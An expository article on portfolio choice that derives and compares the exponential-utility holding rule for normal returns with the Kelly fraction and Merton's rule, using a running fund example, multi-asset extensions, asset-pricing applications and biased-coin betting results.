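# Exponential utility with normal returns and the Kelly fraction: two rules for how much to put at risk

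## Utility, risk aversion and the two rules in brief

Portfolio choice is the part of financial economics that deals with how an investor should divide money among assets. The simplest version of the problem has two assets. The safe one, such as a short-term government bill, pays a known rate of interest. The risky one, such as a fund of company shares, has an uncertain return that is higher on average. The investor only has to decide how much to put into the risky asset.

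Economists and gamblers have each arrived at a formula for how much to put at risk. The economists' formula starts from the investor's attitude to risk. If exponential utility describes that attitude and the risky returns follow a bell curve, the formula gives a dollar amount that doesn't depend on the investor's wealth. The gamblers' formula, the Kelly rule, starts from long-run growth and gives a percentage of the investor's current wealth. Both formulas divide the risky asset's average return above the safe rate by the variance of that return, and at one particular level of wealth they lead to the same purchase.

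### One gamble and its certainty equivalent

An investor who cared only about the average outcome would put everything into the risky asset and borrow to buy more. Most people put much less at risk. The usual explanation goes back to a Latin paper that the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). Bernoulli argued that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man, so the value of a gamble depends on who is taking it. If a very poor man has a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, at even odds, he would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price.

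Expected utility is a procedure for choosing between uncertain outcomes. The investor assigns a number u(W), the utility, to every level of wealth W they might end up with. For each choice, they average the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and then pick the choice with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for this procedure in 1944. In *Risk and choice*, a review of the field, Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013) describe expected utility as the most widely used theory of its kind, though they acknowledge that laboratory experiments have found many violations and that the theory in this form takes the probabilities as known.

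In Bernoulli's example, two players own 100 ducats each, and each stakes 50 on an even chance. Each player ends up with either 50 or 150 ducats, so expected wealth is still 100 and the game is fair. Bernoulli took utility to be the logarithm of wealth. The natural logarithms of 50 and 150 are 3.91 and 5.01, and their average, 4.46, is the logarithm of 86.6. The player therefore values the gamble the same as 86.6 ducats for sure, an amount economists call the certainty equivalent. It is 13.4 ducats less than the expected 100, and this difference is the cost of the risk to the player, even at fair odds. For a player who owns 200 ducats and stakes the same 50, the cost is only 6.4 ducats.

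Bernoulli derived the logarithm by assuming that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. He knew that this could fail, and gave the example of a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. Any concave utility curve (one that flattens as wealth rises), not just the logarithm, puts the certainty equivalent of a gamble below its expected value. Economists call an investor with such a curve risk-averse.

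### Absolute and relative risk aversion

How much an investor dislikes risk depends on how sharply the utility curve bends. The second derivative, u''(W), measures the bend, but it is no use by itself: multiply every utility by ten and u'' becomes ten times as large, although no choice changes. Dividing by the slope u'(W) removes the problem and gives the absolute risk aversion,

a = −u''(W)/u'(W).

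The measure of risk aversion, a, comes from Pratt (1992), *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, a reprint of a 1964 article, and from work that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1965. Norstad (1999), in *An Introduction to Utility Theory*, proves that two utility functions with the same a at every level of wealth always lead to the same choices.

To avoid a small fair gamble, an investor would pay roughly half of a times the variance of the gamble in dollars. For example, an investor with a = 0.00001 would pay about $5 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $1,000, since the variance is 1,000 squared, or one million. The same investor would pay about $20 to avoid a $2,000 gamble, because variance grows with the square of the stake.

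Absolute risk aversion, a, is a rate per unit of money, so a value of 0.00001 per dollar is the same as 0.01 per thousand dollars. Relative risk aversion, γ = W × a, where W is wealth, has no unit and measures aversion to gambles of a fixed share of wealth. With a = 0.00001 per dollar, an investor with $100,000 has a relative risk aversion of 1, and one with $1 million has 10.

### Exponential, power and log utility

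Exponential utility, u(W) = −exp(−aW), has the same absolute risk aversion at every level of wealth, a property known as constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Its values are all negative, which is harmless because only comparisons between them matter.

Power utility, u(W) = W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), equal to γ at every level of wealth. Its absolute risk aversion is γ/W, which falls as wealth rises. The formula is undefined at γ = 1 because the denominator is zero, so log utility, u(W) = ln W, is used for that case. Bernoulli's player therefore belongs to the power family, with γ = 1.

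The figures below show what Bernoulli's gamble costs under each kind of utility, with each ducat converted to $1,000. The exponential investor has a = 0.00001, so at a wealth of $100,000 their relative risk aversion is 1, the same as under log utility.

| Utility | Owns $100,000, stakes $50,000 | Owns $200,000, stakes $50,000 | Owns $200,000, stakes $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log (γ = 1) | $13,400 | $6,400 | $26,800 |
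| Power, γ = 2 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| Exponential, a = 0.00001 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $43,400 |

If wealth doubles and the stake stays the same, the risk costs the exponential investor exactly as much as before, but it costs the log and power investors about half as much. If the stake doubles too, the log and power investors lose the same share of their wealth to risk as they did originally, while the exponential investor's cost rises to more than three and a half times its original amount.

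The difference also applies to investing. Norstad gives the example of an asset that gains 20% or loses 10% with equal probability. An investor with exponential utility who puts in $1,000 when their wealth is $1,000 would put in the same amount if their wealth were $2,000 or $1 million. An investor with power utility who puts in half of their wealth at $1,000 would also put in half at $1 million. Norstad quotes the economist William Sharpe, who considered constant relative risk aversion "much closer to the preferences of most investors", though he did not think it fitted all of them.

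### The fund and the investor

The running example is a fund and an investor with W = $100,000. The fund's excess mean m, its expected return minus the safe interest rate, is 5% a year. At a safe rate of 3%, say, the fund would return 8% on average. Only the excess matters for the decision, because money outside the fund earns the safe rate anyway. The standard deviation σ of the fund's return is 25%. The variance σ² is the expected squared distance of the return from its mean, here 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. (In the formulas, percentages become decimals.)

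If returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the mean and the variance fix the probability of every outcome. In about two years out of three, the fund's excess return lies between −20% and +30%. It is below zero in roughly 42% of years, so an investor can hold the fund for quite a while before the 5% average becomes apparent. The left tail of the curve never ends, so there is a tiny probability, well under one in 50,000 a year, of losing more than the whole price of the fund, which is impossible for a shareholder. Elm Wealth's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024), a technical note from an investment firm, counts the possibility of negative prices as a defect of the assumption.

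All the rules below divide by the variance, and Elm Wealth gives a reason. If returns in successive periods are independent, mean and variance both grow in proportion to time, so their ratio is the same over any period. Over a quarter the fund has an excess mean of 1.25% and a variance of 0.015625, which gives 0.8, the same as over a year. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, so the Sharpe ratio, S = m/σ, which investors often use to judge a fund, is 0.2 over a year but 0.1 over a quarter. An investor who set the holding by m/σ would therefore change it when switching from yearly to quarterly figures.

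The investor can state the decision as a number of dollars, x, or as a fraction of wealth, f = x/W. With wealth of $100,000, holding $80,000 in the fund is the same as holding 80%. But if wealth rises to $120,000, an investor who keeps the dollar amount fixed still wants $80,000 in the fund, while one who keeps the fraction fixed wants $96,000.

### The rules

An investor with exponential utility who faces normal returns over a single period should hold

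x = m/(aσ²)

dollars in the risky asset, a result that takes one short calculation with the bell curve. With a = 0.00001 this comes to 0.05/(0.00001 × 0.0625) = $80,000. Double the risk aversion and the holding halves to $40,000. Wealth does not appear in the formula. The pairing of exponential utility with the normal distribution began in the planning of farms rather than portfolios: Paris (2015), writing on agricultural models, traces it to Freund (1956), in *The Introduction of Risk into a Programming Model*.

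Freund's article appeared in July 1956. In the same month Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, approached the question of stakes from communication engineering. His gambler gets advance word of results over an unreliable wire and bets again and again, reinvesting the winnings. Staking everything each time would maximise expected wealth, and would also bankrupt the gambler sooner or later. Kelly maximised the growth rate of the gambler's capital instead, and the best policy turned out to be a fixed fraction of capital on every bet. For an asset that the investor can trade continuously, the Kelly fraction is

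f = m/σ².

For the fund it is 0.05/0.0625 = 0.8, or 80% of wealth. The formula has no place for the investor's risk aversion.

Maximising the growth rate is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is how Thorp (1997) states the criterion in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. A Kelly bettor therefore makes the same choices as Bernoulli's player. Kelly denied that the logarithm had anything to do with how his gambler valued money. He wrote that it appears because it is "additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. He added that a gambler whose wife allowed him to bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, should maximise expected value.

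The third rule is more general. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, considered an investor who trades continuously and spends part of the money along the way. With power utility, the best fraction is

f = m/(γσ²)

at every level of wealth and at every date. Log utility, with γ = 1, gives the Kelly fraction of 80%. An investor with γ = 2 holds 40%. With γ = 0.5 the fraction is 160%, so the investor borrows $60,000 and puts $160,000 into the fund. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio works out at S/γ, which is 20% a year for the Kelly investor and 10% for the one with γ = 2. Merton also solved the exponential case in continuous time and again found a constant number of dollars in the risky asset, a pattern that he considered less plausible as a description of behaviour.

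The exponential rule has the same form as Merton's rule when the holding is expressed as a fraction of wealth. That fraction is m/(aWσ²), where aW is the exponential investor's relative risk aversion at wealth W. With a = 0.00001 and wealth of $100,000, aW equals 1, so the exponential investor and the Kelly investor both buy $80,000 of the fund. If each has $200,000 instead, the exponential investor's relative risk aversion is 2. That investor still holds $80,000, now 40% of wealth, while the Kelly investor holds $160,000.

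## One year in one fund with normal returns: deriving the exponential-utility rule

The exponential rule solves a one-year problem. The investor has W = $100,000 today, puts x dollars into the fund, leaves the rest at the safe rate r, and doesn't trade again until the year is over. Only wealth on the last day counts. Econ-ARK's *Portfolio Choice With CARA Utility*, a teaching note from Johns Hopkins University, and Sigalov's *Asset Pricing Notes* both state the problem in dollars, so W stays in the equations until it cancels.

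### Why starting wealth drops out

Let z stand for the fund's return over the year minus the safe rate. It is normal, with mean m = 0.05 and standard deviation σ = 0.25. Money in the fund earns r + z and the rest earns r, so final wealth is

W₁ = W(1 + r) + xz.

Scaling and shifting a normal variable gives another normal variable, so W₁ is also normal, with mean W(1 + r) + xm and standard deviation xσ. At a safe rate of 3%, an investor who puts $80,000 into the fund ends the year with an average of $107,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. This result holds for only one period, because wealth after two years of reinvestment depends on one year's return multiplied by the next year's, and as Sigalov points out, compounded normal returns are not normal.

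Exponential utility turns the sum in W₁ into a product:

−exp(−aW₁) = −exp(−aW(1 + r)) × exp(−axz).

Starting wealth and the safe rate appear only in exp(−aW(1 + r)), a positive number that doesn't depend on x. It scales the expected utility of every holding by the same amount, so it can't change which holding is best. Wealth would drop out in the same way if z weren't normally distributed.

In *Portfolio Selection Under Exponential and Quadratic Utility*, Buccola (1982) studied a California tomato grower who could sell part of the crop under a contract paying variable costs plus a markup, and the rest at the harvest-time market price. Buccola fitted both an exponential utility curve and a quadratic one, whose absolute risk aversion rises with wealth, to the grower's stated preferences. Fixed costs reduce final wealth by a known amount, so changing them is like changing the grower's starting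 wealth. When Buccola changed them, the acreage assigned to the contract changed under the quadratic curve but not under the exponential one. At a contract price of 132% of variable costs, the contract's share of the acreage was about 13% under the exponential curve and about 24% under the quadratic curve with low fixed costs.

Wealth drops out of the rule, which Econ-ARK finds hard to believe because it implies that Warren Buffett and Homer Simpson should hold the same number of dollars in the risky asset. That follows only if both have the same a, which the theory doesn't require. But the rule does imply that each person's dollar holding should stay the same when their own wealth changes.

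### The closed form, and where it needs the bell curve

What remains is the average of exp(−axz) over all the values that z could take. To find it, multiply exp(−axz) by the height of the bell curve at z and add up over every z. The height is a constant times exp(−(z − m)²/(2σ²)), so the exponents add, and completing the square regroups them:

−axz − (z − m)²/(2σ²) = −(z − (m − axσ²))²/(2σ²) − axm + a²x²σ²/2.

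The squared term on the right is the exponent of another bell curve. It has the same width as the original, but its centre is at m − axσ² instead of m. The area under any bell curve is one, so that term integrates away and leaves

E[exp(−axz)] = exp(−axm + a²x²σ²/2).

*Mean Variance Utility*, a lecture note that follows a textbook by the economist Thomas Sargent, obtains the result by the same regrouping.

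This step requires normal returns. Markov (2025), in *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach*, observes that expected exponential utility is always an instance of the moment generating function, the average of exp(tz) for a number t, which is known for all the common distributions. For the normal distribution, the logarithm of that function has only two terms, one in the mean and one in the variance. For any other distribution with a risky outcome, it has further terms, beginning with skewness, and the best holding depends on them too.

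The extra terms can greatly change the optimal holding. *Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization* (Luxenberg and Boyd, 2022) gives the example of an asset that doubles the investor's stake with probability 95% and loses all of it with probability 5%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the mean-and-variance formula gives a holding of 4.74 times the investor's wealth, but the holding that maximises expected exponential utility is 1.47 times wealth.

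### The certainty equivalent and the best holding

The certainty equivalent, C, is the amount at which −exp(−aC) equals the expected utility. Taking logarithms gives

C = W(1 + r) + xm − ax²σ²/2.

The investor values final wealth at what the safe asset would pay, plus the expected gain from holding the fund instead, minus an adjustment for risk, which is a/2 times the variance of final wealth. Pratt's approximation for small gambles has the same form, but with exponential utility and normal returns it is exact for gambles of any size.

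For the running example with $80,000 in the fund, C is $103,000 + $4,000 − $2,000 = $105,000.

The expected gain grows in proportion to x and the charge for risk grows with its square. So the first few dollars in the fund carry almost no charge, and any investor with a positive excess mean should hold at least something. One more dollar in the fund adds m to the expected gain and axσ² to the charge. With a = 0.00001 and $40,000 already in the fund, another $1,000 adds $50 of expected gain and about $25 of risk charge, so the investor should go on buying. At $80,000 the two are equal. Setting m = axσ² and solving for x gives the rule:

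x = m/(aσ²).

With a = 0.00002 it gives $40,000.

The shifted bell curve from the derivation also shows why the investor stops at $80,000. Multiplying by exp(−axz) puts extra weight on bad years, because an extra dollar adds more utility when the investor has less. In the weighted curve, the fund's average excess return is m − axσ², which is 5% − 5%, or zero, with $80,000 in the fund. With years weighted this way, the fund is no better than the safe asset, so the investor has no reason to buy more of it or sell any.

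Substituting the best holding into C shows how much the fund is worth to the investor. The gain over holding only the safe asset is

m²/(2aσ²) = S²/(2a),

where S is the Sharpe ratio. For the running example this is 0.04/0.00002 = $2,000 a year. With a = 0.00002 it is $1,000. The standard deviation of final wealth, xσ, works out at S/a, or $20,000. Both results depend on the fund only through its Sharpe ratio. Suppose a second company offered a fund with twice the excess mean and twice the standard deviation, 10% and 50%. The rule would cut the holding to $40,000, the investor would face the same $20,000 of risk, and the gain would still be $2,000.

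### Holding too little or too much

The next table shows the certainty equivalent for a range of holdings, measured as a gain over the safe asset. Holdings above $100,000 require borrowing at the safe rate.

| Dollars in the fund | Expected gain | Charge for risk, a = 0.00001 | Net gain, a = 0.00001 | Net gain, a = 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $125 | $875 | $750 |
| $40,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
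| $80,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $120,000 | $6,000 | $4,500 | $1,500 | −$3,000 |
| $160,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 | −$8,000 |

An investor who holds c times the best amount gives up (1 − c)² of the maximum gain, so holding half the best amount gives up a quarter of the gain and holding twice the best amount gives up all of it. The loss is symmetric around the best amount, so holding $40,000 too little is as bad as holding $40,000 too much. But an investor can fall short by at most 100% and can overshoot by any amount.

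An investor who invests 10% too much or too little loses only 1% of the gain, or $20 a year. This is reassuring, because few people could state their own a precisely. But it is easy to get a wrong by a factor of two, and then the direction of the error matters. Someone whose true a is 0.00002 but who invests as if it were 0.00001 gets no benefit from the fund in certainty-equivalent terms. Someone who makes the opposite mistake keeps three quarters of the benefit.

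### Freund's contribution

The certainty equivalent goes back to Freund's 1956 article on farm planning. Buccola credits Freund with showing that, for a decision maker with exponential utility and normal returns, it equals expected wealth minus *a*/2 times the variance. Whelan (2026) writes in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets* that Freund noted this combination leads to the same problem as trading off mean against variance, but didn't derive the best mix of risky assets.

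Writers on finance have often overlooked the article. Luxenberg and Boyd write that Merton appears to have been the first to notice the connection, in 1969, but the article showed it in 1956.

The economist Harry Markowitz had proposed choosing portfolios by mean and variance in 1952. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Risk Modeling*, a textbook chapter on mathematical programming, say that Freund apparently developed his model independently and that Freund's version became the most commonly used. Markowitz's version minimises variance for a chosen level of expected income, while Freund's maximises expected income minus a multiple of the variance. Both produce the same set of efficient portfolios, but McCarl and Spreen prefer Freund's because its risk coefficient describes the decision maker, whereas a sensible income target depends on the available investments.

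In the running example, an investor who aims for an expected gain of $4,000 buys $80,000 of the fund when its excess mean is 5%. If the excess mean falls to 2.5%, the same target requires $160,000, so the investor doubles the holding even though the fund has become worse. An investor who keeps a at 0.00001 instead cuts the holding from $80,000 to $40,000.

McCarl and Spreen list other justifications for using mean and variance besides exponential utility with normal returns. Expected utility also reduces to a trade-off between the two if the distributions of the available outcomes differ only in location and scale, and the trade-off is a good approximation when the risk is small compared with wealth. Quadratic utility also justifies using mean and variance, though it implies that people become more averse to a gamble of fixed size as they grow richer.

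### Several risky assets

With more than one risky asset, the investor must consider how the assets move together. Suppose a second fund, holding foreign shares, has an excess mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 20%, and its correlation with the first fund is 0.5. The covariance of the two returns is the correlation times both standard deviations, 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.025. Assume the returns are jointly normal, so any combination of the two funds has a normal return.

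The certainty equivalent has the same form as before, with the variance of the whole portfolio in the charge for risk. For each fund, the investor buys until the excess mean equals the extra risk charge from one more dollar:

0.05 = a(0.0625x₁ + 0.025x₂)

0.04 = a(0.025x₁ + 0.04x₂).

The covariance term links the two holdings. They tend to fall together, so each dollar in foreign shares makes adding to the first fund riskier. With a = 0.00001, the solution is x₁ = $53,333 and x₂ = $66,667.

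For any number of assets, the equations are m = aΣx, where m is now the list of excess means, x is the list of holdings, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. Multiplying by the inverse of the matrix gives

x = Σ⁻¹m/a.

The investor would put $80,000 in the first fund if it were the only one available, or $100,000 in the foreign fund if that were the only one. With both available, the investor puts in a total of $120,000, because the funds' returns are positively correlated. The gain in certainty equivalent rises from $2,000 with one fund to $2,667 with both. If the returns were uncorrelated, the investor would hold $80,000 in the first fund and $100,000 in the foreign fund, and gain $4,000.

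An asset that is worth holding on its own can be worth nothing to an investor who already has another. If the foreign fund's excess mean were 2% instead of 4%, an investor who could buy no other fund would put $50,000 into it. If the first fund were also available, the best amount would be zero, because the foreign fund's return would only just compensate for the risk it shares with the first. With an excess mean below 2%, the investor would do best to sell the foreign fund short, which means borrowing shares of it and selling them.

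Risk aversion enters the formula only as a divisor. An investor with a = 0.00002 holds $26,667 and $33,333, half as much of each fund as the less cautious investor, but still $4 in the first fund for every $5 in the second. All investors with exponential utility who agree about the means and covariances therefore hold the same mix, whatever their a. This mix, which economists call the tangency portfolio, has the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.231 here against 0.2 for either fund alone. An investor who wants less risk gives up the least expected return by moving money from the mix into the safe asset, without changing the proportions within the mix. Whelan credits James Tobin (1958) with the general principle of separating the mix from the scale, and traces the formula to John Lintner (1965).

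The result depends on the investor being free to borrow and lend at the safe rate. McCarl and Spreen give an example of an investor who has $500 to spend on four stocks and can neither borrow nor sell short. With very low risk aversion, the investor puts all the money into the stock with the highest return per dollar. As risk aversion rises, the investor adds a second stock, then a third and a fourth, so cautious and bold investors hold different mixes. The mixes differ because an investor who can't borrow to take more risk has to shift money towards riskier stocks instead. The investor leaves some of the $500 unspent only at very high levels of risk aversion, and beyond that point the proportions of the stocks stay the same.

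Sigalov shows that the shared mix doesn't require exponential utility, at least approximately, when the reward for risk is small. An investor with any smooth utility curve should then hold roughly the mean divided by the product of the variance and their absolute risk aversion at current wealth. Whelan objects that this calculation doesn't bound the error at realistic rewards, and offers an approximation that replaces the variance with σ² + m². For the exponential investor in the running example, this gives about $76,900, 4% less than the exact $80,000. With several assets, Whelan's approximation changes the scale of the portfolio but not its mix.

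Whelan then tested the mix on US shares and long-term government bonds from 1926 to 2026, for investors with power utility. The formula puts 40% of the risky money into shares at every level of risk aversion. A more accurate calculation, which allows for skewness and extreme returns, gives 36% to 38% for relative risk aversion from 1 to 5. So the advice to hold one common mix still works reasonably well without the exponential assumption. The advice on how many dollars to put at risk is less robust, because an investor's absolute risk aversion usually changes with wealth, which changes the total risky holding.

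### Utility of return and utility of wealth

Many papers in quantitative finance apply the exponential function to the return on the portfolio instead of to final wealth. Write b for the coefficient in that case, so that utility is −exp(−b × return). If the investor has a fraction f of their wealth in the fund, the portfolio's return is r + fz, and the same derivation leads to

f = m/(bσ²).

This is a fixed percentage, and wealth no longer appears even in the set-up. Markov and Markov (2023), in *Portfolio Optimization Rules beyond the Mean-Variance Approach*, derive it for an investor with one dollar to invest. Markov (2025) includes initial wealth in the notation but notes that "we always rescale" it to 1. *Non-fundamental Home Bias in International Equity Markets* (2020) explicitly replaces final wealth with the return, on the grounds that once today's wealth is known, the return determines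 final wealth.

For one investor on one date, applying the utility to the return instead of to final wealth doesn't change the holding. Final wealth is W times one plus the return, so a coefficient of a on wealth has the same effect as a coefficient of b = aW on the return. In the running example, b is 1.

Keeping b fixed while wealth changes is inconsistent with exponential utility of wealth. If wealth doubles and b stays at 1, the holding doubles too, but an investor with exponential utility of wealth would keep the same holding. Leaving b at 1 implicitly halves the investor's absolute risk aversion. The formula looks like the exponential rule, but as wealth changes it behaves like Merton's rule for power utility. A reader of a paper that fixes b could easily conclude, wrongly, that exponential utility recommends holding a constant fraction of wealth in the fund.

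The usual vocabulary makes this harder to spot. *Non-fundamental Home Bias* calls its coefficient the index of absolute risk aversion. That is correct for risk to the return, but measured against wealth, the same number is relative risk aversion. Whelan's derivation avoids the problem by keeping initial wealth in the formula and calling aW the investor's relative risk aversion at that wealth.

A tiny coefficient, such as 0.00001, usually means that utility is a function of wealth in dollars, and one between 1 and 10 usually means that it is a function of return.

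The coefficient in McCarl and Spreen's version of Freund's model multiplies the whole variance, not half of it, so it equals a/2. An investor who mistook it for a would buy twice the best amount and lose the entire benefit of the fund.

### Why models of market prices use this pairing

Econ-ARK reports that exponential utility is going out of fashion in economics and finance because of what it implies about wealth. But the same property is very convenient in asset pricing theory.

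To explain a price, an economist has to add up what everyone wants to buy. Suppose that a share will pay an uncertain amount v at the end of the year, that v is normal, and that the price today is P. The rule, in shares instead of dollars, says that an investor should buy

(E[v] − (1 + r)P)/(a × Var[v])

shares. This is a straight line in the price, and also in the expected payoff. Since wealth doesn't appear, the total demand is the same however wealth is spread across investors. If they differ in risk aversion, only the average of 1/a matters.

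Take a share with an expected payoff of $108 and a standard deviation of $25, a safe rate of 3%, and investors who all have a = 0.00001. If there are 800 shares per investor, demand equals supply at a price of

P = (108 − 0.00001 × 800 × 625)/1.03 = $100.

At that price, the share has an expected return of 8%, an excess mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 25%, like the fund in the running example, and each investor holds $80,000 of it. The excess mean, which was given in the investor's problem, is determined here by the model as the reward investors need for holding all the existing shares. With 1,600 shares per investor, the price would fall to about $95.

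Linear demand becomes more useful when investors have different information. In 1976 the economist Sanford Grossman studied a market in which each trader has their own imperfect estimate of a share's future value. Under normal distributions, the expected payoff is a linear function of a trader's estimate, and the remaining variance is the same whatever the estimate is. Demands are therefore linear in the estimates, and Grossman found an equilibrium in which traders can infer the average estimate from the price. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the price then gives each trader better information than their own estimate. The lecture notes *Grossman 1976* add that this makes a trader's own estimate redundant, so if estimates cost even a tiny amount, nobody would pay for one, and the equilibrium would break down.

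Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, resolved this by adding noise. Some traders pay to learn part of the payoff, and the others see only the price. The supply of shares varies randomly, and the uninformed traders can't observe it. A high price might therefore reflect good news or a shortage of shares, so information keeps some value and some traders are still willing to pay for it. Grossman and Stiglitz began with seven conjectures about such markets and couldn't prove any of them in general. When they assumed exponential utility and normal variables, they could solve for the price and verify all seven. The price was again a linear function of the news and the supply.

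The convenience of exponential utility may have shaped the conclusions. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, argues that exponential utility is the only kind under which prices reveal everything traders know. In the model, an asset pays $1 or nothing. Suppose three equally rich traders start from even odds, and their private evidence leads them to put the chance of a payout at 50%, 50% and 90%. In another market, the figures are 50%, 75% and 75%. In both markets, the combined evidence gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a payout.

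If the traders have exponential utility with the same a and haven't yet learned from the price, the price is 67.5 cents in both markets. With log utility it is 63.3 cents in one and 66.7 cents in the other, so the price no longer tracks the combined evidence. Breugem's numerical solutions show that some information stays hidden even after the traders learn what they can from the price. If that is right, economists who added random supply to keep prices from revealing all the information were fixing a problem caused by their choice of utility function.

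## Repeated bets on a biased coin: deriving the Kelly fraction and the exponential bettor's stake

Unlike a normally distributed return, a bet on a coin has only two possible outcomes, so a few lines of algebra give both the Kelly fraction and the exponential bettor's stake exactly. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, greater than one half, and a bettor with $100,000 can stake any amount on heads at even money, winning an amount equal to the stake on heads and losing the stake on tails. The bettor can play repeatedly, and money held back earns no interest.

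### The fraction that maximises growth

Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* illustrates Kelly's warning against staking everything every time with a bet that has a 2/3 chance of winning and is offered once a day for 20 days. A bettor who always stakes everything multiplies their money by 315 on average. That average comes entirely from the 0.03% chance of winning all 20 bets and ending up with about a million times the starting amount, because a single loss leaves the bettor with nothing.

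Now suppose the bettor stakes the same fraction f of current wealth each time. Heads multiplies wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f, so after N tosses with H heads the bettor has

W × (1 + f)^H × (1 − f)^(N − H).

The order of the heads and tails doesn't matter. Taking the logarithm of the growth in wealth and dividing by N gives the average growth per toss:

(H/N) × ln(1 + f) + (1 − H/N) × ln(1 − f).

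By the law of large numbers, the share of heads, H/N, settles down to p as the tosses go on. The growth per toss therefore settles down to

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It is positive at f = 0 and falls steadily as f rises, so growth is greatest where the slope is zero. That happens when p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), which gives the Kelly fraction for an even-money bet:

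f = 2p − 1.

With p = 0.6 the fraction is 20%. The bettor stakes $20,000 on the first toss, then $24,000 after a win or $16,000 after a loss. The next table compares the 20% fraction with others on the same coin.

| Fraction staked | Growth per toss | Wealth after 60 heads in 100 tosses | Expected wealth after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450,000 | $724,000 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749,000 | $5.1 million |
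| 30% | 1.5% | $437,000 | $34 million |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78,000 | $220 million |
| 50% | −3.4% | $3,300 | $1.4 billion |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky runs pull up the average. But a bettor who stakes 50% and gets exactly the expected number of heads loses nearly everything.

In Kelly's set-up, p is the probability that the gambler's wire transmits a result correctly. Kelly measured growth in logarithms to base two because the highest achievable growth rate then equals the rate, in bits, at which the wire carries information, as the engineer Claude Shannon had defined it. A wire that transmits every result correctly carries one bit per result and lets the gambler double their money each time. A wire that transmits 60% of results correctly carries 0.029 bits per result, and 2 to the power 0.029 is 1.02, which is the 2% growth per toss in the table.

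### What the long run guarantees

The growth rate g(f) is a limit as the number of tosses grows, and a bettor's actual growth rate after 100 tosses can be far from it. The number of heads will lie between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time. With 50 heads, the Kelly bettor's $100,000 shrinks to $13,000, and with 70 it grows to $43 million. The bettor needs at least 56 heads to make a profit and has roughly an 18% chance of getting fewer.

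It also takes many tosses to compare bettors reliably. On the same tosses, the Kelly bettor is ahead of someone who stakes 10% whenever more than about 57.5% of the tosses are heads. The chance of this is about 70% after 100 tosses and 94% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the tosses continue. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that the long run can be quite long for risky investments, such as many business ventures, though a moderate number of plays may be enough when the risk is low.

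Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the fraction 2p − 1 will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction. He left open how the rule compares with strategies that change the fraction over time or in response to past results.

The long-run growth rate is too coarse to answer this question. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, give the example of two strategies that turn one dollar into 1 and exp(√n) dollars after n bets. Both have a long-run growth rate of zero, because the second strategy's growth rate per bet, √n/n, shrinks towards zero. Yet after 10,000 bets the first bettor has one dollar and the second has about 2.7 × 10⁴³ dollars.

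### What Breiman proved

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman divided the wealth from an arbitrary strategy by the wealth from Kelly's. He proved that, as the bets go on, this ratio converges to a finite limit with probability one, and that the expected value of the limit is at most 1.

Whether the limit is zero depends on how much expected growth the other strategy gives up in total. Someone who always stakes 10% on the 60% coin gives up about 0.5% on every toss. These losses add up without limit, so the ratio of that bettor's wealth to the Kelly bettor's goes to zero. Someone who stakes 10% for the first 100 tosses and then switches to 20% gives up a finite amount, so the ratio settles at a positive number, which may be above 1 if the early tosses went badly.

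Finkelstein and Whitley, who extended Breiman's results to a wider class of bets, pointed out a weakness in the expected ratio as a test. Suppose a rival stakes a fraction s on one toss of the 60% coin. The rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's is (1 + s)/1.2 after heads and (1 − s)/0.8 after tails, and the expected value is

0.6 × (1 + s)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − s)/0.8 = 1,

whatever s is. Even a rival who stakes everything gets a perfect score. Turning the ratio upside down repairs the test: Finkelstein and Whitley proved that the Kelly bettor's wealth divided by the rival's has an expected value of at least 1, with equality only if the two make equivalent bets. Against a rival who stakes 10%, it is about 1.01 after one toss.

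Breiman also showed that, under a mild technical condition, Kelly's strategy has the lowest expected number of bets to reach a target as the target grows. Another strategy may reach a finite target sooner, but the expected number of bets it saves stays below a fixed limit however large the target is. On the 60% coin, turning $100,000 into $10 million takes around 230 tosses at the Kelly fraction and around 306 at a stake of 10%.

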